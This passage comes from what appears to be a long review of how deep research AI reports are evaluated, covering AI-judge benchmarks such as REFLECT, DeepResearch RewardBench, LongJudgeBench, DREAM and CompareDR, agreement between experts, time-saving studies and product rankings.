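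A judge's knowledge can also be out of date. Two judges called the 15.4 billion yuan earned by the Chinese film *Nezha 2* a fabrication, seemingly because the film came out in 2025 and they didn't know about it. Qwen3 also misread the Chinese unit and made the figure ten times too large. Both reports gave the same correct figure, but only one lost credit for it. Likewise, a judge whose training data ends before New York introduced congestion pricing might mark down a report on congestion for saying that the city charges drivers.

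### One planted error

An AI judge's disagreement with a human verdict doesn't show what the judge overlooked. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) therefore built the REFLECT benchmark from errors they planted themselves.

They start with a trajectory or a report from a strong agent and pick one of 17 error types. After checking that a passage doesn't already contain that error, they have a language model rewrite the passage to introduce it and change nothing else. Two annotators confirm that the edited version has the error, that the original doesn't, and that the edit caused no other major problem. Their agreement was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This produced 472 pairs, with 140 errors in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in finished reports.

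The edits are small. One swaps two citation numbers, and another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, in a report on fertilising crops. A third reverses a vehicle routing report's advice on two traffic models, so that it recommends each for the kind of congestion that suits the other.

In the main test, the judge scores the two versions separately and passes only if S(original) > S(edited). These are the pass rates for three of the 14 judges:

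| Where the error is | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report: missing or off-topic content | 58 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 43.1% |
| Report: wrong citation, missing evidence or invented fact | 83 | 51.8% | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| Report: poor wording | 30 | 43.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Report: parts that contradict each other | 29 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| **All report errors** | 200 | **47.5%** | **35.0%** | **46.5%** |
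| **All reasoning errors** | 140 | **26.4%** | **19.3%** | **45.7%** |
| **All tool-use errors** | 132 | **54.5%** | **53.0%** | **27.3%** |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall results on reports and tool use, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did best on reasoning. No judge reached 55% in any of the three areas. GPT-OSS-120B found the most reasoning errors but only half as many tool-use errors as the other two judges.

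A tie counts as a miss, which may be why these numbers are below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 on a few general qualities may well give a long report the same marks whether it says "selenate" or "selenite". Qwen3-32B, another of the judges, passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which is what would happen if it gave both versions the same score every time, but not if it guessed.

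The pass rates don't separate ties from cases where the flawed report scored higher. If all of GPT-5.3-Codex's misses were ties, every verdict it gave would be correct, but if it scored the flawed report higher in all of them, its verdicts would be worthless.

Some of the misses are also reasonable. One edit changes "admits" to "admit", and few experts would lower a report's mark for that. Missing the reversed advice on traffic models is much more serious.

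*DEEPRUBRIC*'s judge usually passed a similar test, but each report in that test had several wrong facts, and the judge had a rubric written for the question. The general qualities in REFLECT, such as coherence, give a judge little reason to check any particular fact.

Judges did better when they marked a single step or passage instead of the whole text. On report errors, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Part of this gain is probably artificial, because the judge seems to have received the passage that contained the error. In a real evaluation nobody knows where the errors are, so the judge would have to mark every passage and would have more chances to find errors that aren't there. Marking passages separately can also miss problems that are only visible in the whole report. For example, a paragraph on New York's political fight over its charge may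 be fine by itself but off the report's topic.

Leyao Wang and colleagues also let judges compare the two versions directly, in both orders. The most accurate set-ups were pairwise ones in which the judge reasoned before answering, but they were also among the most expensive, and the paper reports these results only as part of a cost comparison. Pairwise judging should help here because the two texts are identical except for one passage. It may help less with reports from rival products, which differ in almost every sentence.

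### Choosing between real reports

DeepResearch RewardBench tests judges on reports that different systems wrote for the same request. Liu and colleagues collected the reports for tasks from DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, a similar benchmark, and scored them with each benchmark's own method. To keep length from deciding the result, they kept only groups of reports whose lengths differed by at most 10%. They also dropped groups with large gaps in score, which would have been too easy to judge. This left 331 comparisons (160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four).

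The length filter may not have worked every time. In the web protocol example above, which comes from this benchmark, one report is four times as long as the other.

The 19 judges included general language models and dedicated reward models, which developers train to score text for reinforcement learning. The table shows three general models, the best reward model, and the rate that guessing would achieve.

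| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full ranking of three | Best of four | Full ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Best reward model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25% | 4.2% |

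General models beat the reward models by a wide margin at comparing pairs of reports. Every judge was less accurate when ranking three or four reports, but some of that drop is expected, because a judge has to get both neighbouring pairs right to rank three correctly. Qwen3 got 81.3% of pairs right, so it should rank three reports correctly about 66% of the time and four about 54%. It did slightly better than that, so more reports didn't make it a worse judge. GPT-4.1 did get worse, scoring below the 84% or so on rankings of three that its 91.9% on pairs should have given.

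Judges were about 25 percentage points less accurate on pairs of reports when they scored each report alone than when they compared the two. They gave most reports a score of 80 or 85, so reports of clearly different quality tied or came out in the wrong order. This probably also happened in REFLECT, and it is a good reason to distrust a leaderboard whose judge scores each report alone with a single overall mark.

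But the correct answers in this benchmark were initially based on scores from AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reports from DeepResearch Bench, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the rest. A judge could therefore do well by matching Gemini's preferences, whether or not they are good ones. Liu and colleagues reply that neither model was among the 19 judges and that annotators with a PhD, or studying for one, checked the labels.

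That helps less than it seems to. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average, is in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 helped score some of the ResearcherBench reports at an early stage, and its result on pairs is suspiciously far above its other results. The annotators agreed on only 63% of rankings at first, and on about 85% after discussion. They also dropped cases in which people completely disagreed with the AI's verdict, which are the cases that would show AI judges at their worst.

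The error analysis has the same problem. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts and attributed 63.5% of them to judges using criteria other than the rubric's. In one case, the question was whether small language models learn better from reinforcement learning or from distillation (copying a larger model). The winning report had 21 references that repeatedly pointed to one model and one blog post. The losing report had 32 different sources and recent experimental results, but a third of the rubric's weight was for explaining why distillation is better. All three judges preferred the losing report, and an expert might well agree with them.

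The gap between comparing and scoring is more trustworthy than the gap between general and reward models, because each judge is compared with itself. The general models may lead partly because other general models supplied the answers.

### Checking judges against experts

LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tests AI judges on six collections of deep research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of judges. All of the labels come from people, and Chen and colleagues reject a similar benchmark because it got most of its labels from an AI judge.

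Chen and colleagues tried seven models, one of them with and without extended thinking, and gave each a rubric, reference material, both or neither. The average accuracy over the 32 combinations was 56.4%, and the best was 67.4%, for Qwen3-Max with reference material. They compare these figures with 50% for guessing. That comparison is a little harsh on judges that score texts separately, since a tie counts as wrong unless the experts also tied.

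Two of the collections contain deep research reports. Averaged over the judges, the results were:

| Reports | Without rubric or reference | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| 640 new reports in Chinese and English | 41.8% | 47.9% |

The 70.8% is about as good as anyone could expect, because the experts who marked those reports agreed with one another only 68% of the time. The poor result on the new reports is more worrying, because differences of opinion among the annotators probably don't explain it. Their agreement was high, at 0.76 on a scale up to 1. Some prompts deliberately encouraged false signs of authority and hidden flaws in logic, and the annotators marked structure, presentation and bias. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents' tables, figures and layout also made them harder to judge.

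A rubric doesn't always help, and on average it lowered accuracy on the medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Accuracy fell as length increased on the new reports, but it was highest on the second-shortest quarter of the DeepResearch Bench reports.

Coverage can mislead a judge. In one example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. For the congestion request, a similar failure would be a long, tidy report on the history of road pricing that barely compares the three cities.

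None of these three benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. DeepResearch RewardBench came out in November 2026, but its best-known judges are from 2025.

### Giving the judge a search engine

A better model still can't know about a figure published yesterday unless it looks it up. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DREAM* that an evaluator needs capabilities similar to those of the system it marks, including search. They call this capability parity.

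Their evaluator first researches the request and uses what it finds to write two sets of questions. One is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about facts that a current report should include. The other is about the reasoning, with a plan for checking each question. To test accuracy, the evaluator extracts the 30 most important factual claims and searches for evidence on them, whether or not the report cites a source. It words its queries neutrally. For the congestion report, it would search for "New York traffic after congestion charge", because "New York traffic fell 10%" would favour pages that repeat the claim. It collects evidence for and against each claim, and claims that it can't settle don't affect the score.

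Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the checklist on 20 fast-changing topics, such as the deadline for TikTok's owner to sell its American business. They had an agent write three reports on each topic, one with current information and two with search results that stopped at an earlier date. They also scored the reports with RACE, DeepResearch Bench's scoring method.

| Information ends in | DREAM's checklist | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight |
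|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| January 2025 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| January 2024 | 22.3 | 44.8 | 41.7 |

RACE gave reports that were almost a year out of date nearly the same scores as current ones. Its criteria for the TikTok question covered whether the report gave the deadline and explained any extensions, which a report with an old deadline can also do. DREAM's checklist required the current deadline. Old reports were bound to lose points on a list of recent facts, so the size of the drop in their DREAM scores isn't very informative, but RACE's failure to penalize them is. Even with DREAM's checklist, the January 2025 report scored higher than the current one on two of the 20 topics.

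Another test used 15 pairs of true and false claims, each with a source that supports it. As the researchers replaced more of the true claims with false ones, DREAM's accuracy score fell almost in proportion. DeepResearch Bench's citation check stayed at about 100%, as it had to, because it only measures whether a page supports a claim. Many of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth or a staged Moon landing, which a good model would reject without searching. A better test would use false claims that a careful researcher could plausibly cite, such as an old study's estimate that 46% of Bitcoin transactions involved illegal activity.

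Ben Avraham and colleagues also planted bad reasoning, such as circular arguments and selective evidence, in ten reports. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40% on average and RACE's by about 9%, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. These results matter for evaluating synthesis, though ten pairs is a small sample.

The clearest evidence for search itself comes from people who rated how easily someone could verify each checklist question, on a scale from 0 to 1, without seeing any scores. Questions from an agent without search averaged 0.75, and questions from the same kind of agent with search averaged 0.91. For questions about reasoning, the average rose from 0.67 to 0.80.

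Searching makes each evaluation slower and more expensive. An evaluator that searches is also exposed to errors on the web. If other sites have copied the newspaper's misprinted figure for New York, a neutral query will find several pages with the same figure.

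## What do expert readers find when they judge the reports?

Tests of AI judges usually treat human experts' judgments as correct. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined the experts as well as the AI judge. They work at the Allen Institute for AI, which built ScholarQA-CS2, the science benchmark on which DR Tulu outscored OpenAI's product.

### Five experts and 600 comparisons

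ScholarQA-CS2 asks real users' questions about computer science. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each report on four qualities, and the average is the report's score:

- **Answer recall** is the share of the necessary points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- **Citation precision** and **citation recall** have roughly their usual meanings, except that a citation counts towards precision even if it only partly supports its claim.

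Hwang and colleagues hired five experts through the freelancing site Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The reports came from six systems, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's products. Each set of three reports contains three pairs to compare, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Each ranking took an expert 45 to 50 minutes, for a total of at least 300 hours.

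Two smaller experiments varied the task and how well the experts knew the subject:

| Questions | How the experts got them | What they judged | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | At random | Which report they preferred | 600 |
| 20 | Chose ones close to their own field | Each quality, then which report they preferred | 60 |
| 25 | Wrote their own, on topics they knew intimately | Each quality, then which report they preferred | 75 |

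The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the 600 pairs. The benchmark's AI judge agreed with an expert's verdict 51.6% of the time, almost as often as a second expert did. Six judge set-ups, using Gemini, Claude and GPT models, agreed with the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. A better judge may not help much when the experts disagree this often.

The benchmark was better at ranking whole systems. These are the final rankings:

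| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's research system | 1 | 1 |
| Allen Institute's small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Hwang and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

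The six systems form 15 pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of 11 pairs and disagree on four, so Kendall's τ is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. The published figure is 0.40, perhaps because it combines separate results for the benchmark's two sets of 100 questions. For individual reports, τ was only 0.25. Averaging over many reports cancels out some of the noise, so the benchmark is more useful for choosing a product than for deciding whether to trust a single report.

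Three of the four disagreements involve Elicit, a research assistant for scientists. Without Elicit, the correlation between the system rankings rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on pairs where the two experts agreed. But the 1.00 is based on five systems, after excluding the one involved in most of the disagreements. Hwang and colleagues think the experts may have marked Elicit down because the study put every report into the same format, which didn't suit Elicit's reports.

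### What counts as agreement

Suppose two experts rank three reports on congestion charges. The first gives A gold, B silver and C bronze. The second can't choose between A and B, so gives both gold and C bronze. They agree that A and B are better than C, but the first prefers A to B while the second ranks them equally.

The strict rule, which Hwang and colleagues used for the 55.0%, counts a one-sided tie as a disagreement, so these two experts agree on two pairs out of three, or 67%. If such a tie earns half credit, they score 2.5 out of three, or 83%. Hwang and colleagues report that half credit raises their figure from 55.0% to 82.9%.

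That can't be quite right, because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, and half credit for all of them would bring the total to only 77.5%. Full credit for pairs where only one expert called a tie would work. In that case, about 28% of pairs would be of that kind, and the experts would have chosen opposite winners in 17%. Whatever the exact rule was, most of the disagreement seems to be between an expert with a mild preference and one with none, which is much less worrying than experts choosing opposite winners.

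Agreement also depends on which systems the experts compare:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Experts with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Best, middling and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The benchmark agreed with experts least when the systems were close in quality. This makes sense because large differences in quality are easier to judge, though the rows with two systems probably rest on only about 40 pairs each. Systems of similar quality are also the ones people most want a benchmark to tell apart.

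An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled and which systems were compared. ResearchQA's experts, for example, agreed with one another 84% of the time, but they compared reports from three systems, not six.

Another way to check an AI judge is to compare its marks with experts' marks. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had three experts mark 120 reports from Alibaba's Qwen product, then adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its marks closer to theirs. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's quality marks still differed from the experts' by 0.72 on average. That is more than the largest gap, 0.61, between the overall quality scores of the four commercial products it then marked. Averaging over 100 reports per product removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias toward one product's style,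 and the researchers had adjusted the judge using only Qwen's reports.

### Liking a report and rating its qualities

An expert who prefers one report hasn't necessarily judged it better on any particular quality. In the two smaller experiments, the experts rated each quality as well as giving an overall verdict, so Hwang and colleagues could compare the AI judge's marks with both. The table shows how often they agreed on a pair:

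| AI judge's mark | Chosen questions: overall preference | Chosen questions: same quality | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

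The AI judge's marks for answer recall had only 25% agreement with the experts' overall preferences, which makes them look useless. Agreement was about 60% when the experts instead judged whether the report covered what they expected, which is what recall is supposed to measure. This was the biggest gap for any of the marks. A developer who validated a recall score against overall preferences might discard a measure that works reasonably well.

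Citation precision didn't improve, possibly because the experts picked five to eight central claims from each report and the AI judge picked its own. To remove that difference, Hwang and colleagues gave 15 AI researchers the same 80 claims that the judge had marked. The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a given citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient.

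By contrast, the people who checked Jeong's medical citations were more lenient than the judge. This may be because they had no medical training, whereas the Allen Institute's 15 readers were checking claims in their own field.

The experts also compared three lists of the points a good answer should contain. They preferred the benchmark's list, which a model assembles from points proposed for each question, in 70% of its match-ups. They preferred a list written by people in 28% of its match-ups. The comparison covered just 25 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that human-written rubrics are better.

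### Knowing the field and knowing the question

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is closer to an expert who knows the general field than to one who knows the exact question. The judge's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the experts had chosen questions near their field, and on 57.3% when they had written the questions themselves (last row of the table above).

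This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages are 39 pairs out of 60 and 43 out of 75, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The two experiments also used different questions, and only the one with self-written questions included the mathematician and replaced Elicit with another research system, Falcon. On answer relevance the difference was reversed, with the judge agreeing more often with the experts who had written the question (54.7% against 43.3%).

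Hwang and colleagues' follow-up on relevance is more convincing. They showed the experts 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed, along with any reasons the judge had given. Some experts had written the question, and others worked near its field. Both groups stuck to their own verdict about 15% to 17% of the time, but experts near the field were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while those who had written the question were more likely to call the difference a matter of taste. For the congestion report, a transport economist might accept the judge's reason for calling a paragraph on parking fees irrelevant, while someone who had spent years studying Stockholm's trial might say its relevance depends on what the reader wants to know.

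The experts also valued different things. One mostly preferred the reports they had rated highly for relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation recall. They also cared to different degrees about organisation, flow and background, which the benchmark doesn't score. Human rankings of commercial products, such as those that Xie and colleagues and Wu and colleagues collected, therefore depend partly on whose preferences they average.

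### AI reports against expert-written ones

A preference for one AI report over another doesn't show whether either is as good as what a person would write. The best-known comparison with human writing tested OpenScholar, a system that retrieves passages from 45 million scientific papers and writes a cited answer. Its makers, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, published it in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the University of Washington, 16 scientists compared its answers with those of subject experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. That rose to 70% when OpenScholar used GPT-4o as its underlying model. The scientists preferred answers from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time.

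The gain from 32% to 70% is good evidence that retrieval helps, because the model was the same. The results are weaker evidence that OpenScholar writes as well as an expert. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the human answers averaged 424. The *Nature* paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, but an expert asked for a longer answer could presumably have covered more. The university's account doesn't mention whether the scientists knew which answers came from people, though the difference in length would have been a strong hint.

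An ordinary chatbot got less favorable results in medicine. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, healthcare professionals, mostly physicians, submitted difficult questions about drug treatment, and evaluators compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers. The physicians' answers were clearly better. Factually wrong information was three to eight times as common in ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers suspect that finding and correcting its errors could sometimes take longer than writing the answer from scratch. In an earlier study the paper discusses, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's replies when patients asked questions on social media. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Deep research products read their sources before answering, so their error rates should be lower, but neither study can show by how much.

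### When specialists test their own subject

Some researchers have used the products to write a review of a subject they know well. These audits are small, but a specialist can notice what a report leaves out.

In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had OpenAI's and Google's products each write reports on the topics of three published surveys, which cover language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. They rated the six reports from 0 to 5 on a list of questions, using the surveys as a reference. The questions cover hallucination, the choice of sources, whether links work, how recent the information is, and how the report compares with an ordinary Google search.

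The three reviewers found little outright misinformation. The main problem was source selection. Both products were poor at identifying the most valuable research, cited Facebook and Reddit alongside academic papers, and relied more on existing surveys and summaries than on the original studies. Searching Google by hand turned up better and more recent work on a wider range of topics. The reviewers also wrote the paper, and one of the reference surveys was Tonja's, so they were hardly neutral. The products they reviewed were from early 2025, and they recommend repeating the exercise with more reports and reviewers.

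*Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes a similar test by specialists in oculomics, the study of what the eye can reveal about the health of the rest of the body. In early 2025, they asked four AI tools for a full review article. The tools didn't consistently include the landmark papers, so the specialists added a list of essential citations to the request. Someone new to the field wouldn't know which papers to list, or that any were missing.

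Other specialists have become much more positive. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers, Haman and Školník, tested ChatGPT on a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed didn't exist. When they repeated the test two years later with deep research, it was very effective at finding real and influential papers, and they now strongly recommend it.

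### Does a report save time?

There is much less evidence on how people use the reports than on which ones they prefer. Most of the evidence on use is about chatbots and older research tools, and much of it consists of people's own estimates.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a time saving means little unless errors in the finished work are counted too. He imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst does better, but the final brief still contains two wrong figures.

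He proposes a break-even cost per error:

λ* = (minutes saved per task) / (extra undetected errors per task)

If each AI report saves a city's transport officials an average of 60 minutes, but the reports leave five more undetected errors per hundred, λ* is 60 / 0.05 = 1,200 minutes. The reports are worth using only if an undetected error takes less than 20 hours to deal with. A misspelt name takes far less, but a congestion charge based on the wrong comparison could take far more.

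Lijo also gives an example of how much the estimate depends on what it includes. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it said leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts. The GDPval paper estimates that GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert reviews every result and redoes the failures.

The most direct comparison for research reports comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, had two junior researchers separately review the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One could use AI tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Elicit and Consensus) and the other couldn't. They recorded their hours:

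| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing studies | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** |

Before revisions, the researcher with AI had used 36% fewer hours than the researcher without it. But the government departments that had commissioned the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and the extra revisions reduced the saving to 23%. The finished reviews were similar in quality, but they shared only four references out of about 20 each. Each condition had only one person, so the difference in hours could be a difference between the two people. The tools were also from 2024, before deep research products existed.

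Avis and colleagues ran a larger but looser trial for the UK Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Ten researchers used AI tools, though not deep research products, on 19 evidence reviews and similar documents, and recorded their impressions. Of their comments on speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative. Of those on quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. Nobody timed the work against a comparison group, so the comments on speed show only how fast the tools felt to the researchers.

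In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied a more expert group. Thirteen climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write an assessment of whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. They spent about 46.5 hours in total and estimated that the job would normally take 100 to 200. The study had no comparison group working without AI, the scientists are co-authors of the paper, and some of the other authors work at Google DeepMind. The scientists' estimates are also somewhat inconsistent, because almost a third of them put the speed-up at more than tenfold, which would mean over 465 hours of work without AI.

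In the same study, Buck and colleagues matched the sentences of the AI's draft with those of the experts' final report. About 94% of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, but 58% of the final report's sentences were new. A draft sentence counts as "retained" if the final report has a sentence on the same theme, even if the two disagree. In one such pair, the draft recommended refining the use of statistical early warning signals, and the final report recommended moving beyond them. The 94% therefore doesn't measure how much of the draft was correct.

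The most important corrections were about certainty. The draft claimed full scientific consensus that the currents are weakening, which the scientists contradicted. They also lowered the confidence that humans are the cause from medium to low, and added missing evidence that the currents have been more stable than previously thought. None of the 13 scientists fully trusted the assistant afterwards. A reader without their knowledge would have had no obvious reason to question a confident, well-written draft.

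### How much checking readers do

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians edited AI drafts of 24 reports on patients with chronic diseases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only around 8% of the text. But they didn't feel they had saved much time, because they were responsible for every statement and had to verify each one.

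Fan and colleagues counted the claims with a cited source in 100 deep research reports from each of four products. The average report had about 25 for Perplexity, 78 for Gemini, 109 for OpenAI and 117 for Qwen. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked articles based on data, with AI tools to help, and averaged six verdicts in 24 minutes. At that pace of about four minutes per verdict, checking every cited claim would take roughly an hour and 40 minutes for an average Perplexity report and more than seven hours for an average OpenAI report.

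Many citations in a research report would be quicker to check than that, because the link is already there and the 22 people chose which claims to investigate. But even at one minute each, checking the citations in the OpenAI report would take almost two hours.

Few readers are likely to check a report's citations thoroughly. Researchers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) checked citations selectively, depending on their time, their interest and how important the claim seemed. One said, "I don't have time to review every reference paper". In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Peer reviewers are supposed to be unusually careful readers,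 so a busy official probably checks less.

Checking the most important claims first is sensible, but it depends on the reader knowing which claims are doubtful. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review briefs with nine figures each. When he told the model that the author's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but false confidence could plausibly have the same effect on them.

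The closest evidence on decisions comes from a study of consultants, which Lijo also discusses. Its researchers deliberately chose a task just beyond what the AI could do well. Consultants who used the AI finished faster than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. They used a general AI model, not a deep research product. None of the other studies in this section followed a report through to a decision.

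## Which products score highest, and why do the rankings disagree?

In late 2026, ChatGPT's deep research has the strongest record, with Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch close behind. Gemini's rank is much less clear, because it came a close second in one recent study and eighth of nine in another.

The eighth place comes from CompareDR, the newest comparison. Wu and colleagues took 40 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, from three older benchmarks (22 from DeepResearch Bench II, 12 from ResearchRubrics and 6 from DeepResearch Bench). Nine systems each wrote a report on every request, for a total of 360 reports.

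| System | Model | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | GPT-6 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 | **83.08** |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 93.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 66.6 | **82.62** |
| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 74.5 | **78.86** |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 86.7 | 69.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 45.3 | **66.93** |
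| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax M3 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 57.6 | **64.46** |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 46.8 | 46.3 | **58.96** |
| DuMate | Not disclosed | 82.9 | 50.2 | 35.1 | 37.9 | 44.1 | **56.06** |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.3 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 27.7 | 33.4 | **51.22** |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 70.2 | 39.6 | 16.1 | 14.2 | 12.4 | **38.45** |

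### How the scores work

CompareDR judges reports in two ways. For 776 of its criteria, GPT-5.5 marks one report at a time from 1 to 5. For the other 323, it compares two reports and chooses one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better. On the congestion request, GPT-5.5 might mark each report on whether it states what London's figure measures, then decide which of two reports better explains why the cities' figures differ.

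Before each comparison, software maps the claims in both reports and finds the passages relevant to the criterion. The judge sees every pair in both orders. A statistical model then estimates how well each report would do against the other eight, on a scale from 0 to 100. The responsiveness score (whether the report does what the user asked) uses only the marks each report gets on its own. Reasoning and synthesis use only comparisons, readability uses almost only comparisons, and evidence uses both.

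The comparison scores are therefore relative. The nine reasoning scores average 50, as do the nine synthesis scores, because a report gains points only when another loses them. ChatGPT's reasoning score of 74.8 means that its reasoning usually beat its rivals', and adding a few weak systems to the test would raise that score.

The total score weights responsiveness and evidence at 30% each, readability at 20%, and reasoning and synthesis together at 20%. The top two are 0.46 points apart, and moving four percentage points of weight from readability to reasoning and synthesis would put LongCat first.

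### How well do the scores match a human reader?

A member of the project team read 80 pairs of reports without knowing which products had written them, and chose the better one or called a tie. CompareDR agreed with the reader on 69 pairs, or 86%. The 11 disagreements were all seven pairs that the reader had called ties, and four pairs where CompareDR picked the report that the reader had rejected.

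That is much higher than the 55% agreement between two experts in Hwang and colleagues' study, but the figures aren't comparable because Wu and colleagues deliberately included pairs with large gaps in score, which are easier to judge. They also used only one reader, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. The elaborate method did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 with no list of criteria, which matched the reader on 67 pairs. The scoring methods of the three original benchmarks matched the reader on 51.

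The 80 pairs also come from an earlier set of reports by seven systems, in which LongCat ranked third with 68.77. Most of the other products have the same responsiveness score in both sets, so the main change seems to be a new batch of LongCat reports. The human reader did not judge these newer reports, which ranked second.

In another test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 reports and had an AI agent rewrite each one in three ways, to make it better, worse, or different but equally good. People approved the editing plans and checked the results. The test then measured whether each scoring method could distinguish the three kinds of rewrite. It covered 119 of the 120 rewrites, because one lacked a score from one method.

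| Method | Better (of 40) | Worse (of 40) | Equal (of 39) | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 32 | 19 | 26 | 64.7% |
| Same criteria, one report at a time | 6 | 14 | 29 | 41.2% |
| RACE (DeepResearch Bench's method) | 12 | 20 | 17 | 41.2% |
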